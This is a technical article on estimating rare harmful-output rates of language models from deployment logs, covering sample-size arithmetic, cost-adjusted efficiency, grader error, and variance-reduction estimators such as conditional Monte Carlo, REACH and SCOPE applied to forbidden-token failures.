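# Estimating rare harmful-output rates from deployment logs with variance reduction

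## What the rate means and why counting is expensive

A harmful-output rate is the share of a language model's answers that fail in some defined way, such as giving usable instructions for a weapon or describing a web search that the model never ran. These rates are usually small. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, reports production rates for disallowed content from about one in a million answers to about one in a thousand. Small rates still matter because models answer so many queries. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) notes that a model with a failure rate of one in a million, answering a million queries a day, produces one harmful output a day on average.

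The obvious way to estimate such a rate is to grade a random sample of answers and count the failures. This works well enough for common failures, but rare ones require a very large sample. Variance reduction techniques reach the same precision with fewer samples, and the ones relevant here do so without changing the expected value of the reported rate. Most of them are older than language models and come from the simulation of rare events in engineering and finance.

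### The log, the grader and the unit of count

The estimates come from the deployment log, which stores real prompts and the model's answers, along with any saved scores or token probabilities. A token is the word or word fragment that a model produces at each step. Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026. They excluded temporary chats, enterprise customers, API traffic and conversations with file attachments. Their rates therefore describe only the remaining traffic, and no statistical technique can recover the rates for the traffic they excluded.

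A grader, which can be a person, a rule or another model, then decides which answers count as failures. A rule might search for strings in the format of a credit card number. Williams and colleagues used a language model, GPT-5 Thinking, with a separate grading prompt for each type of misbehaviour, and they note that their rates are the outputs of fixed measurement procedures that may be imperfect. Human graders are imperfect too. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), clinicians who judged the same mental-health answers agreed with one another 71 to 77% of the time. A reported rate is the rate at which a particular grader labels answers as failures, so readers need to know which grader was used.

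The same flagged outputs give different failure rates depending on whether we count turns, conversations or users. Suppose a week's log holds 200,000 assistant turns (a turn is one answer from the model) in 40,000 conversations from 10,000 users. The grader flags 20 turns, which occur in 10 conversations from 5 users. The failure rate is then 1 in 10,000 per turn, 1 in 4,000 per conversation and 1 in 2,000 per user. All three figures are correct, and the largest is five times the smallest.

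Published figures show gaps of this size. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, compared with 0.01% of messages. These are signs in what users wrote rather than model failures, but the arithmetic is the same. A per-user rate also depends on the length of the window, because a user has more chances to encounter a failure in a month than in a week.

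The measured rate also depends, less obviously, on how the evaluator draws the sample. Williams and colleagues drew turns uniformly from production traffic, so a conversation with thirty turns had thirty chances to be sampled. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, regenerated only the final turn in each of roughly 100,000 public conversations, so long and short conversations counted equally. If a model fails more often late in long conversations, the two designs will produce different per-turn rates for the same model and users.

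### The realised rate and the underlying rate

A rule can detect some failures exactly, such as an answer that contains one particular banned web address. Running the rule takes almost no compute, so an evaluator can apply it to a whole log. If it finds 25 failures in 10 million turns, the realised rate, meaning the share of units in this log that failed, is 2.5 per million. This rate has no sampling error because the rule checked every turn.

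The underlying rate is the probability that the deployed model fails on a randomly drawn unit of traffic. Even a complete count of the month's failures leaves this rate uncertain. Different users could have written that month, and the same users could have received different answers because the model picks each token at random from a probability distribution. If the underlying rate were 2.5 per million and failures were independent, the count in a log of this size would fall between 15 and 35 in about 19 months out of 20. A rise from 25 failures to 32 the next month is therefore very weak evidence that the model has become worse.

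Official death statistics have the same feature. *Implementation of New Data Presentation Standards for Rates and Counts for Mortality*, by Kochanek, Murphy and colleagues, describes the practice of the US National Center for Health Statistics. Complete counts of deaths have no sampling error, but the paper treats each year's count as one of many that could have arisen under the same circumstances. It gives the relative standard error (the standard deviation of an estimate divided by the rate) as 1/√D for D deaths. For data up to 2022, the Center withheld any rate based on fewer than 20 deaths, where this error reaches 23%. The 25 failures above are slightly over that threshold.

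Which of the two rates an evaluator needs depends on how it will be used. In *On Probability As a Basis For Action* (1975), W. Edwards Deming called a study enumerative when the action concerns the material counted, such as paying for a shipload of ore, and analytic when it concerns the process that produced the material. A complete count settles only an enumerative question. A company that has to notify every user who received a harmful answer has an enumerative problem and needs the realised rate. A company deciding whether to keep a model online, or whether the new version fails less often than the old one, has an analytic problem, and most safety claims are also analytic.

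An underlying rate belongs to a model, a system prompt (the standing instructions that the operator places before every conversation) and a stretch of traffic, so an estimate that names only the model is hard to interpret. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more within a single model's deployment than between one model and its successor, although changes to the system prompt complicate that comparison. Deming was right to worry that the exact conditions of a test never recur. But his conclusion that nobody can therefore compute the risk of a wrong decision in an analytic problem seems too strong for a model that will face much the same traffic next week.

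With an expensive grader the evaluator labels only part of the log, and the estimate of the underlying rate then contains two errors. Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Pro-Active Inference*, a paper on choosing which items to label, write them as a sum:

estimate − underlying rate = (estimate − realised rate) + (realised rate − underlying rate)

The first bracket comes from labelling only some of the entries, and it vanishes once the whole log is labelled. The second comes from the log being a single draw of traffic, and more labelling does not reduce it. *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference* (2026) separates the same two draws in its formal set-up. In a log of a million turns with an underlying rate of 1 in 10,000, a perfect grader applied to every entry still leaves a relative standard error of 10% in the estimate of the underlying rate. If an evaluator labels 5,000 well-chosen entries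 from that log and reports an error of 3%, that figure may be correct, but it applies to the realised rate.

### Counting failures

Plain counting samples n units at random and estimates the rate as K/n, where K is the number of units the grader flags. Its bias, the difference between its average over many repeated samples and the true rate, is zero. Rare failure rates are hard to estimate because of the estimator's variance, which is the average squared distance between a single estimate and that long-run average.

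Methods other than plain counting can easily introduce bias. An evaluator who labels mostly the entries that a classifier flags, then takes a simple average of the labels, will overstate the rate. Wu and colleagues warn about this kind of selection bias. For most of their comparisons, Williams and colleagues deliberately accept some bias by reporting the smoothed estimate (K + ½)/(n + 1) instead of K/n, to keep ratios between two rates finite when one count is zero. With 100,000 outputs, smoothing raises the average estimate by half a percent if the true rate is 1 in 1,000. If the true rate is one in a million, the smoothed estimate averages about six in a million.

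The variance takes a few lines to derive. Score a graded output 1 if it failed and 0 if it did not, and let p be the underlying rate. The mean score is p. Since 0 and 1 are their own squares, the mean of the squared score is also p, and the variance of one score is p − p², or p(1 − p). Averaging n independent scores divides the variance by n, so the standard deviation of the estimate is √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing by p gives the relative standard error:

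√((1 − p)/(np)) ≈ 1/√(np) when p is small.

We divide the error by p because how much an error matters depends on the size of the rate. An error of 0.01 percentage points is excellent when the rate is 1% and useless when the rate is one in a million. The variance p(1 − p) alone makes rare rates look easy to measure, because it shrinks as failures get rarer. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) explains that an estimate of a tiny probability is meaningful only if its error is small relative to that probability, and that the relative error of plain counting grows without limit as p falls.

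The product np is the expected number of failures in the sample, so precision depends almost entirely on how many failures the evaluator finds. A hundred failures give a relative standard error of 10%, whether they came from a hundred thousand outputs or a hundred million. *Rare Event Simulation* (2015) solves the formula for n, which gives a sample size of n ≈ 1/(pδ²) for a target relative standard error δ. A 10% target therefore requires about 100/p outputs.

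| Underlying rate | Outputs for 50% relative standard error | Outputs for 20% | Outputs for 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,000 | 25,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 40,000 | 250,000 | 1 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 400,000 | 2.5 million | 10 million |
| 1 in a million | 4 million | 25 million | 100 million |

If each graded output cost one cent, the bottom right-hand cell would cost a million dollars, for one type of failure in one model. A 10% relative error is a modest target, since it means a 95% interval of about 20% either way. *Rare-event Probability Estimation via Empirical Likelihood Maximization* (2013) gives the example of a one-in-a-million event, which takes ten billion samples to estimate with a 1% relative error.

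Comparing two models takes even more data. Suppose an old model fails once in 10,000 outputs and a new one fails half as often. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator needs about 470,000 graded outputs from each model. If the new model fails only 10% less often, the evaluator needs about 15 million from each.

All of this assumes that outputs are independent. In the example with 20 failing turns from 5 users, treating the turns as independent gives a relative standard error of 22%. If each user's failures are effectively one event, for example because one person kept pushing on the same topic, the relative standard error is closer to 1/√5, or 45%. Evaluators who count turns without considering which conversations they came from will tend to overstate their precision.

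A sample of 100,000 outputs is far too small to measure a failure rate of one in a million. About 90% of the time, the evaluator finds no failures and reports a rate of zero. The rest of the time, the evaluator finds at least one failure and reports a rate at least ten times too high. The estimator is still unbiased, because the zeros and overestimates average out to the true rate, but no single evaluation produces a figure close to it. Sheahan and Carroll note that in their own 100,000 graded answers, one observed event corresponds to a rate of 0.001%, and a true rate of about 0.003% gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million; the chance is a little under 10%. A count of zero still puts an upper bound on the rate.

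The same arithmetic applies to the reference values that researchers use to test more sophisticated methods. Angell and colleagues compare their estimates with plain counts from 10,000 samples per query. For a query that fails once in 100 samples, the count is a solid reference, with a relative standard error of 10%. For a query that fails once in 10,000, the relative standard error is 100%, so a disagreement between the two methods is weak evidence against either.

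### Comparing methods at equal cost

A method that needs a tenth as many samples is still worse if each sample costs twenty times as much. The standard way to compare methods comes from simulation theory. Let v be the variance of one sample and w its cost. A budget c buys c/w samples, so the variance of their average is v divided by c/w, which is vw/c. Since the budget is the same for every method, the best method is the one with the lowest vw. Peter Glynn and Ward Whitt gave this rule its general form in *The Asymptotic Efficiency of Simulation Estimators* (1992). They showed that it still holds when the cost of a sample is random, with w as the average cost, provided that the budget is large. Language models need this extension because the cost of a sample depends on the length of the answer, which can range from ten tokens to ten thousand.

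For example, suppose a technique cuts the variance per sample to a twentieth of that of plain counting but makes each sample five times as expensive. The product of variance and cost per sample falls to a quarter, so the evaluator reaches the same precision for a quarter of the money. A technique that cuts the variance to a third but makes each sample four times as expensive raises the cost of reaching that precision by a third, even though it looks better than plain counting in a plot against the number of samples.

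*Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) compares its estimator with plain counting for estimating how often particular target strings occur in the output of GPT-2, a small model. The estimator does extra work for each target, so the comparison multiplies its variance by the target's length in tokens plus one, as a stand-in for compute. After this adjustment, half the targets needed at most 1.3% of the compute that plain counting needs for the same variance. With 4,000 samples, the estimator brought 79.7% of targets to a relative standard error of 20% or less, against 11.4% for plain counting. However, these targets are exact strings. Harm is a judgement about a whole answer, and the probability that an unfinished answer will turn out harmful is much harder to compute in advance.

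The costs to include in w depend on the job. Answers in a deployment log already exist, so using one costs only the grading, while a fresh answer must also be generated. If a human expert does the grading, generation is a small part of the cost, and a technique that uses extra compute to save labels is worthwhile. Set-up work counts too. Angell and colleagues report that importance sampling, which draws answers from a deliberately less safe version of the model and weights them back to the real one, matches plain counting with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But someone must first build and tune the less safe version, and then compute each sample's probability under the original model, so the saving in money is smaller than the saving in samples, though it may still be large.

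The potential gain from variance reduction also depends on the failure rate, p. For plain counting, the variance of one sample is about p. According to *Safe Start* (2026), good variance-reduction methods in favourable settings lower it to roughly the order of p², and the number of samples needed then grows only with the logarithm of 1/p. Plain counting is often practical when the rate is 1 in 1,000, but at one in a million an evaluator has little choice but to use variance reduction.

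### Where the noise comes from

An estimate from a deployment log varies with the prompts that arrived, the outputs the model sampled, the entries chosen for labelling and the grader's verdicts. A method that removes noise from one of these sources can leave the others unchanged, so it helps to know which source adds the most noise before choosing a method.

The source of variance that is hardest to reduce is chance in which prompts arrive. If three people in the world ask a certain dangerous question in a given month, some logs will contain all three prompts and others none. Only more traffic reduces this variance, whether it comes from a longer window or a larger share of users.

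The model's own sampling is a second source of randomness, because the same prompt can lead to a safe answer on one occasion and a harmful one on the next. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to several safety-trained models. Olmo-3-7B gave a harmful response to 0.3% of them when it answered once, always choosing the most likely token. When it answered each request 10,000 times with ordinary random sampling, 17.9% of the requests drew at least one harmful response. A log normally holds one answer per prompt, so it records a single outcome, while the evaluator wants the probability of harm. Conditional Monte Carlo reduces this noise by replacing the outcome with the probability of failure given the prefix (everything in the conversation or answer up to that point). How much this reduces the variance depends on how the variance divides between prompts and answers. Filtered Monte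 Carlo does something similar at every step of an answer. *Efficient Generative Prediction for EHR Foundation Models* (2026) applies this idea to models of patient records with the SCOPE estimator, which adds up the probability of a medical event at each next token instead of waiting for the event to appear. Importance sampling and regenerating several answers to each logged prompt also address the randomness in the model's sampling.

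The evaluator fully controls only one source of noise, the choice of which entries to label. In probability sampling, the evaluator gives each log entry a known chance of selection, higher where failures look likely, and weights the labels to correct for the unequal chances. Wu and colleagues also update both the selection and the predictions as labels come in, while keeping the estimate unbiased.

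The remaining source of error is the grader. Some of this is inconsistency, since the grader may pass an answer on one reading and fail it on another. Repeated grading averages this out. The rest is systematic, and sampling more outputs won't reduce it. To correct it, the evaluator needs a set of labels they trust more than the grader's. When failures are rare, this systematic error can matter more than all the other errors combined. OpenAI compares the situation to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Even if an evaluator used a large sample and a flawless design to measure such a rate to within 10%, most of the counted failures could still be false alarms.

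## Conditional Monte Carlo: using the probability of failure instead of the outcome

With conditional Monte Carlo, the evaluator replaces each answer's score of 1 or 0 with the probability of failure given part of what happened, such as the prompt. *Simulation Efficiency and an Introduction to Variance Reduction Methods* (Haugh, 2017) describes the general idea as solving part of a problem exactly and simulating only the rest. Here, prompts still arrive at random, and the evaluator calculates how likely the model is to fail on each one.

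The method estimates the underlying rate. It cannot give the realised rate, because a list of probabilities does not show which answers failed.

### The law of total variance

Let Y be 1 if an answer fails and 0 otherwise. Let V be the probability of failure given the prefix, which for now is just the prompt. V varies from prompt to prompt, and its average, with each prompt weighted by how often it arrives, is the underlying failure rate p. The average of V over a random sample of prompts is therefore an unbiased estimator of p, as is the fraction of sampled answers that fail.

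To compare the variances, split the distance between the outcome and the rate:

Y − p = (Y − V) + (V − p)

Then square both sides and take the average. The cross term, 2(Y − V)(V − p), averages to zero. For any given prompt, V − p is a fixed number, while Y − V is zero on average because V is the mean of Y for that prompt. The average of (Y − V)² for a given prompt is the variance of a yes/no outcome with probability V, which is V(1 − V). This leaves

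variance of Y = average of V(1 − V) + variance of V

which is the law of total variance for a yes/no outcome. The first term on the right comes from luck in the model's sampling and the second from differences between prompts. Conditional Monte Carlo drops the first term and keeps the second. Since V(1 − V) is never negative, the variance of V cannot exceed the variance of Y.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) applies the same decomposition to benchmark scores. In a multiple-choice test where the model answers with a single letter, the evaluator can use the model's probability of the correct letter instead of sampling an answer. If the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, this removes two thirds of the variance. For rare failures, the reduction can be anywhere from zero to far more than two thirds.

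Statisticians often call the technique Rao–Blackwellization. *Rao-Blackwellization in the MCMC era* (Robert and Roberts, 2021) explains that the name comes from a theorem about conditioning on a sufficient statistic, a summary that keeps everything the data contain about the unknown quantity. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (2020) calls the name "less than apt" for simulation, where the conditioning uses no sufficient statistic and lacks the theorem's guarantee of optimality.

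The proof above for a single sample extends to an average of independent samples. When samples depend on one another, conditioning can increase the variance, as could happen with several turns from one conversation. If users leave as soon as the model fails, a failure on one turn rules out failures on later turns. This reduces the variance of the number of failures but not the variance of the sum of the probabilities. The problem mostly disappears if the sample rarely contains two turns from the same conversation.

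### When the gain is large and when it is zero

Suppose 1% of prompts have a 1% chance of failure and the rest have none. The failure rate p is then 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. Plain counting has a variance of p(1 − p) per sample, or about 1.0 × 10⁻⁴. With conditional Monte Carlo, the score is 0.01 on 1% of prompts and 0 on the others, so the average squared score is 0.01 × 0.01² = 10⁻⁶. Subtracting p² = 10⁻⁸ gives a variance of 9.9 × 10⁻⁷ per sample.

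A relative standard error of 10% corresponds to a variance of 10⁻¹⁰ in the final estimate. Dividing each method's per-sample variance by this figure gives the required sample size, which is about 1 million for plain counting and about 9,900 for conditional Monte Carlo. A sample of 9,900 prompts contains about 99 risky ones, and the only error comes from drawing too many or too few of them. Plain counting needs about 100 actual failures for the same precision, and a risky prompt produces one only 1% of the time.

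Now suppose that 1 prompt in 10,000 always leads to a failure and the rest never do. The underlying rate is the same, but V is 1 on the dangerous prompts and 0 on the others, so it always equals the outcome. V(1 − V) is zero for every prompt, which means that using V doesn't reduce the variance and the evaluator still needs a million samples.

Most real cases will lie somewhere between these two. Every row in the table has an underlying rate of 1 in 10,000.

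| Share of prompts at risk | Chance of failure on each | Samples for 10% relative standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100% | 1 million |
| 1 in 5,000 | 50% | 500,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 9,900 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.1% | 900 |
| All | 0.01% | 1 |

The variance falls by a factor of roughly 1/r, where r is the chance of failure on the prompts at risk. If that chance differs between prompts, r is its average over the failures that occurred, which is how often the same prompts would fail again. An evaluator with a few dozen known failures can therefore regenerate those answers to roughly estimate the gain before building anything. Haugh suggests, for a related technique, that a satisfying variance reduction is at least fivefold to tenfold, which here means r below about 10 to 20%. Gains of that size are plausible for real models, because Angell and colleagues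 found many requests that drew a harmful answer at least once in 10,000 attempts but not when the model always chose its most likely token.

Miller advises against using that last setting, known as temperature zero, to remove randomness in the model's answers, because it changes the quantity being measured. In one of his examples, lowering the temperature to zero raises the average score on a true/false test from 2/3 to 3/4 and increases the variance between questions about fivefold. The effect on rare failures can be much worse. If each answer in the 1%-of-1% example were a single token, a model at temperature zero would never fail and the estimate would be zero.

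### When a single token decides the failure

An evaluator rarely knows the chance of failure given only the prompt, but the model computes the exact probability of every possible next token at each step. These probabilities are enough when the appearance of one particular token counts as the failure. This is the case, for example, if an assistant must never call the tool that deletes files and each tool call starts with a token that names the tool.

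*Efficient Generative Prediction for EHR Foundation Models* introduces an estimator for this situation called REACH (Risk Estimation from Anticipated Conditional Hazards). Its inventors designed it to predict medical events from patient records, but the derivation holds for any model that produces one token at a time. It works as follows:

1. Let the model answer a prompt with the forbidden token banned. At each step, set that token's probability to zero and scale up the other probabilities so that they add up to one.
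2. At each step t, record pₜ, the probability that the forbidden token would have had without the ban. This is the hazard, the probability that the failure happens at the next token given that it has not happened yet.
3. When the answer ends, compute R = 1 − ∏(1 − pₜ), where ∏ means multiplying over all the steps.
4. Average R over the sampled prompts.

For example, an answer might have three points where the assistant could plausibly call the deletion tool, with hazards of 0.1%, 2% and 0.5%, and practically zero hazard everywhere else. The chance of no failure at any of the three points is 0.999 × 0.98 × 0.995, or about 0.974, so R is about 2.6%. Under plain counting, this answer would score 0 most of the time and 1 occasionally.

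R has the right average because we can sample each token in two stages without changing the distribution of answers. We first toss a coin that lands heads with probability pₜ. On heads, we output the forbidden token, and on tails, we pick from the other tokens in their usual proportions. The picks on tails do not depend on the coins, so we can make all of them first, which gives the path under the ban, and toss the coins afterwards. Given the path, the chance of at least one head is 1 − ∏(1 − pₜ), which we can calculate without tossing the coins.

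The same result follows from algebra. For any answer that does not contain the forbidden token, the ban divides the probability of each token by 1 − pₜ, so the answer's ordinary probability equals its probability under the ban multiplied by ∏(1 − pₜ). Summing over all such answers shows that the probability of no failure equals the average of ∏(1 − pₜ) over paths generated under the ban. Subtracting both sides from 1 shows that the probability of failure equals the average of R.

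REACH is conditional Monte Carlo, conditioned on the path. By the law of total variance, it reduces the variance per sample by the average of R(1 − R), which the paper calls spontaneity, and can never increase it. The paper also proves that REACH's variance is no higher than that of any importance sampling scheme that raises the forbidden token's probability and leaves the other tokens in their usual proportions. An evaluator who can run REACH therefore has no reason to use that kind of importance sampling, although schemes that steer the whole answer towards danger may still do better.

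The gain depends on how much the path reveals about the outcome in advance. By the law of total variance, the variance of the score cannot fall as the evaluator conditions on more of the answer. Suppose the assistant writes out its reasoning first, has a 1% chance of deciding there to delete the files, and then always acts on its decision. The hazard is close to 1 after a decision to delete and close to 0 otherwise, so R is nearly the same as the outcome and REACH gains almost nothing, even though the chance given the prompt alone is 1%. Miller restricts the use of next-token probabilities to tests without such reasoning for a similar reason. In the hospital records used to test REACH, the method gained little for admission to intensive care because earlier entries usually signal it.

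### Reusing logged answers

REACH requires very little new text if a log already exists. A logged answer without the forbidden token can be used unchanged as a path under the ban. If the token did appear, the evaluator cuts the answer just before it and has the model continue with the token banned. The text before the cut consists entirely of picks made on tails, so the completed path has the same distribution as one generated under the ban from the start. In a log of a million answers with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, only about 100 answers need to be cut and continued.

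Skipping these 100 answers would bias the estimate, because they tend to come from the prompts with the highest hazards. The bias is about 1% in the 1%-of-1% example. But if 1 prompt in 10,000 always leads to the forbidden call, skipping the failed answers removes every such prompt and the estimate falls to zero.

A continuation after a hazard close to 1 can read strangely, because the preceding text introduces a tool call that the model is then prevented from making. This matters little, since R is already close to 1 and later hazards can hardly change it. If the hazard is exactly 1, the score is 1 and the evaluator can stop there. The problem is more serious when the unit of count is a whole conversation, because continuing past the cut then requires new user messages and tool results, and simulated ones may differ from what would have followed.

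Each type of failure requires its own continuations, so tracking dozens of forbidden tools takes a lot of compute. If only the combined rate matters, an evaluator can save compute by banning all the tokens together and summing their probabilities at each step to get a single hazard.

### What the log must hold

Most logs store the text of an answer and perhaps the probabilities of the tokens that the model chose. REACH requires the probability of the forbidden token at every step, including steps where the model chose something else. This adds one number per step for each type of failure, which is easy to save while the model is running. The log must also include the exact token sequence, with the system prompt and any hidden reasoning, and the model version and sampling settings, so the evaluator can generate continuations.

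The saved probabilities must come from the distribution the deployment sampled from, which depends partly on the temperature setting. The software divides the model's raw scores by the temperature before converting them to probabilities, so a temperature below 1 makes unlikely tokens even less likely. Suppose the forbidden token has a probability of 0.1% at temperature 1 and a single other token has the remaining 99.9%. At temperature 0.7, the forbidden token's probability is about 0.005%. An evaluator who saved the temperature-1 probability for a deployment running at 0.7 would overstate this hazard about nineteenfold.

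Many deployments also truncate the distribution, allowing only the 50 most likely tokens, for example, or only the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. Any token outside the permitted set has a hazard of zero. If the log holds probabilities from before truncation, an evaluator could report a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 for a tool call that the deployed system cannot make. An evaluator using these probabilities could also underestimate the failure rate, because truncation slightly raises the probabilities of the tokens that remain.

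A separate problem is that serving software often saves probabilities for only the most likely tokens at each step, say the top 20, even when the model can choose others. Treating the missing hazards as zero biases the estimate downwards, and small hazards add up over a long answer. For example, the forbidden token might never enter the top 20, but if its hazard is one in a million at each of 500 steps, the chance of failure is about 0.05%, which is five times a rate of 1 in 10,000.

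A mixed rule avoids this bias. The evaluator applies the ban and uses the hazard only at steps where the forbidden token is in the top 20. At other steps, the model samples normally, and the answer scores 1 if the forbidden token appears. This is unbiased because the top 20 depends only on the prefix, not on the token the model then chooses. Some software breaks this condition by always adding the chosen token's probability to the saved list. If the model chose the forbidden token from outside the top 20, using its saved probability would replace the correct value of 1 with a tiny number.

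An evaluator without saved probabilities can run the logged text through the model again and compute them. But a different version of the software, different hardware or a compressed copy of the model will produce slightly different raw scores. For an unlikely token, an error of 0.1 in the raw score changes the probability by about 10%. Random errors also bias the average upward, because converting scores to probabilities magnifies upward errors more than downward ones. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, the average hazard comes out about 13% too high, no matter how many answers are graded.

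Two checks can reveal a mismatch. If a token that the model chose has a recomputed probability of zero, the truncation settings are wrong. The second check sums the hazards along the original answers, stopping in each answer after the step where the forbidden token appears, if it appears. The total should roughly equal the number of times the token appeared. With 100 appearances, this check can detect only errors larger than about 20%.

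### Why harm in a whole answer is harder

REACH requires a single token to define the failure, which rules out many failures. Even a tool name may take several tokens. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* handles target strings of several tokens, and mentions forbidden keywords and unsafe API calls (requests to another program) as applications. At each position, its estimator computes the probability that the whole string comes next, which requires extra runs of the model. The same text can also be split into tokens in more than one way, so the string can still appear when its usual split is banned. The estimator computes probabilities for the usual split and counts occurrences of the others, which keeps it unbiased.

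Harm usually depends on the meaning of a complete answer. Instructions for making a weapon can take countless forms, and the last paragraph of an answer can make the rest harmless or dangerous. Computing the probability of harm given the prompt would require grading every possible answer and weighting each by its probability. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ sequences of 100 tokens. *Estimating Great Expectations* shows that knowing the exact expected result at every prefix would remove all variance due to the model's sampling, but notes that computing it is generally intractable.

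The alternative is to train a predictor to estimate the final result from an unfinished answer. The same paper reports a test of this with a very small model that writes children's stories, where the goal was to estimate how often a story's readability score fell within each of 64 ranges. With 6.68 million stories, the learned predictors lowered the variance by a median of about 12% compared with an existing importance sampling method, equivalent to adding about 900,000 stories. This reduction is much smaller than the hundredfold one in the 1%-of-1% example. Readability is also a poor proxy for harm, so a predictor of harmful answers might do better or worse.

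How an evaluator uses a predictor matters as much as the predictor's accuracy. The paper uses its predictors only to reduce noise around the real results. It trains each one on different stories from those it is applied to, so that overfitting doesn't bias the estimate. Averaging a classifier's predictions in place of V is much riskier. If the classifier gives every safe prompt a 0.02% chance of failure, these predictions alone add 2 in 10,000 to the reported rate, which may be more than the true rate. Regenerating several answers to each prompt avoids such errors, but the evaluator has to generate and grade them all.

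### Averaging over the grader's verdict

When the grader is a language model, its verdict is often a single token, such as "yes" for harmful and "no" for harmless. Sampling that token is one reason the grader can give different verdicts on the same answer. The evaluator can instead score the answer with g, the probability the grader assigns to "yes". This is conditional Monte Carlo again, conditioning on the prompt and the answer, and it lowers the variance per sample by the average of g(1 − g).

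Suppose 1 answer in 10,000 is harmful, and the grader gives a "yes" probability g of 90% to harmful answers and 0.01% to harmless ones. Sampled verdicts flag 1.9 answers in 10,000 on average, and more than half of these are false alarms. Averaging g instead cuts the variance by about 57% but doesn't correct the grader's systematic errors, so the estimate still centres on 1.9 in 10,000, nearly twice the true rate. It also doesn't reduce the variance from which answer the model happened to give, since a risky prompt that received a safe answer still scores close to zero.

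The average of g matches the rate from sampled verdicts, but it can differ from the rate under other grading rules. At temperature zero, the grader in this example would output "yes" whenever g is above one half, which would flag exactly the harmful answers and give a rate of 1 in 10,000. An evaluator who switches from that rule to averaging g would see the rate nearly double with no change in the model. The evaluator also needs to sum the probabilities of all tokens that the grading software accepts as a "yes", including variants with a capital letter or a leading space.

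Graders that reason before giving a verdict, such as the one Williams and colleagues used, benefit less from this technique. The probability of "yes" depends on the reasoning the grader has just written and is usually close to 0 or 1. Most of the inconsistency between gradings of the same answer comes from the reasoning, and averaging over it requires grading the answer several times.

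## Filtered Monte Carlo: adding up the risk at each step

Filtered Monte Carlo also replaces random outcomes with expected values, but one step at a time. Paul Glasserman's *Filtered Monte Carlo* (1993) defines it as an estimator made of many parts, each conditioned on an increasing family of σ-fields. A σ-field is roughly a record of what has happened so far, and "increasing" means that the record only grows. Mathematicians call this growing record a filtration, which gives the method its name. The evaluator replaces each part of a sum with its expected value given the history up to that step. To count a shop's customers this way, we would add up the arrival rate from minute to minute instead of adding 1 for each person who walks in.

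Conditional Monte Carlo conditions the whole outcome on one fixed piece of information, such as the prompt, while filtered Monte Carlo conditions each step on a different amount of information. This makes filtered Monte Carlo easier to apply to a log, but it can increase the variance as well as reduce it.

### Summing the hazards

For a language model, the steps are tokens and the history is the prefix. *Efficient Generative Prediction for EHR Foundation Models* calls the token version SCOPE, short for Sum of Conditional Outcome Probability Estimates. Like REACH, it applies when the appearance of a single token counts as the failure. The evaluator takes a logged answer as it stands and adds up the hazards from the first token through the forbidden token, or through the end of the answer if the forbidden token never appears. The estimate is the average of this sum, S, over the sampled answers.

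The earlier answer had hazards of 0.1%, 2% and 0.5% for calling a deletion tool. If the assistant never calls the tool, S is 2.6%, almost the same as the REACH score. If it calls the tool at the second point, S is 2.1%. The average is still correct, even though an answer that failed can score lower than one that did not.

To see why, let Iₜ be 1 if the forbidden token first appears at step t and 0 otherwise. The first appearance happens at most once, so the outcome Y is the sum of all the Iₜ. Given the prefix before step t, the expected value of Iₜ is the hazard pₜ if the answer is still running without a failure, and zero otherwise. Averaged over all answers, Iₜ therefore equals the average hazard at step t, with finished or failed answers counted as zero. Summed over all steps, the Iₜ give Y and these hazards give S, so Y and S have the same average.

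The sum must include the hazard at the step where the failure occurs. If the hazard jumps to 99% in a single step, an evaluator who leaves that step out will miss the failure almost completely.

SCOPE stops at the failure, so it doesn't need the continuations that REACH requires. The proof also doesn't depend on where the text between the model's tokens came from. The prefix can include user messages and tool results, even if they react to what the model wrote, and the sum over a whole conversation up to its first failure is still an unbiased estimate of the per-conversation rate.

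An evaluator can also use one log for any number of failure types, as long as it holds the hazards for each. The check from the previous section compares total hazard with the number of appearances, so an evaluator who has run it only needs to divide that total hazard by the number of answers to get the SCOPE estimate.

### When the sum is noisier than the count

The variance of Y is p − p², as before, and the variance of S is the average of S² minus p². Subtracting one from the other, and using the fact that S also averages p, gives

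variance of S − variance of Y = E[S²] − E[S] = E[S(S − 1)]

where E means the average over answers. SCOPE has a lower variance than counting exactly when E[S(S − 1)] is below zero. An answer with S between 0 and 1 pulls this average down and an answer with S above 1 pushes it up. If S never exceeds 1, SCOPE cannot have a higher variance. For rare failures, the ratio of the two variances is close to E[S²]/E[S], which is easy to compute from a log.

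A sum of hazards can exceed 1 because each hazard assumes that the failure has not happened yet. Suppose that 1 prompt in 10,000 leads to a long answer with a hazard of 1% at each of 1,000 steps, and that other prompts carry no risk. The model almost always fails on the dangerous prompt, after 100 steps on average. S is then 0.01 times the number of steps up to the failure. It averages 1, the same as Y, but it could easily be 0.1 or 3. The average of S² on these prompts is 1.99, compared with 1 for Y², so SCOPE needs about two million answers to reach a relative standard error of 10%, while counting needs one million.

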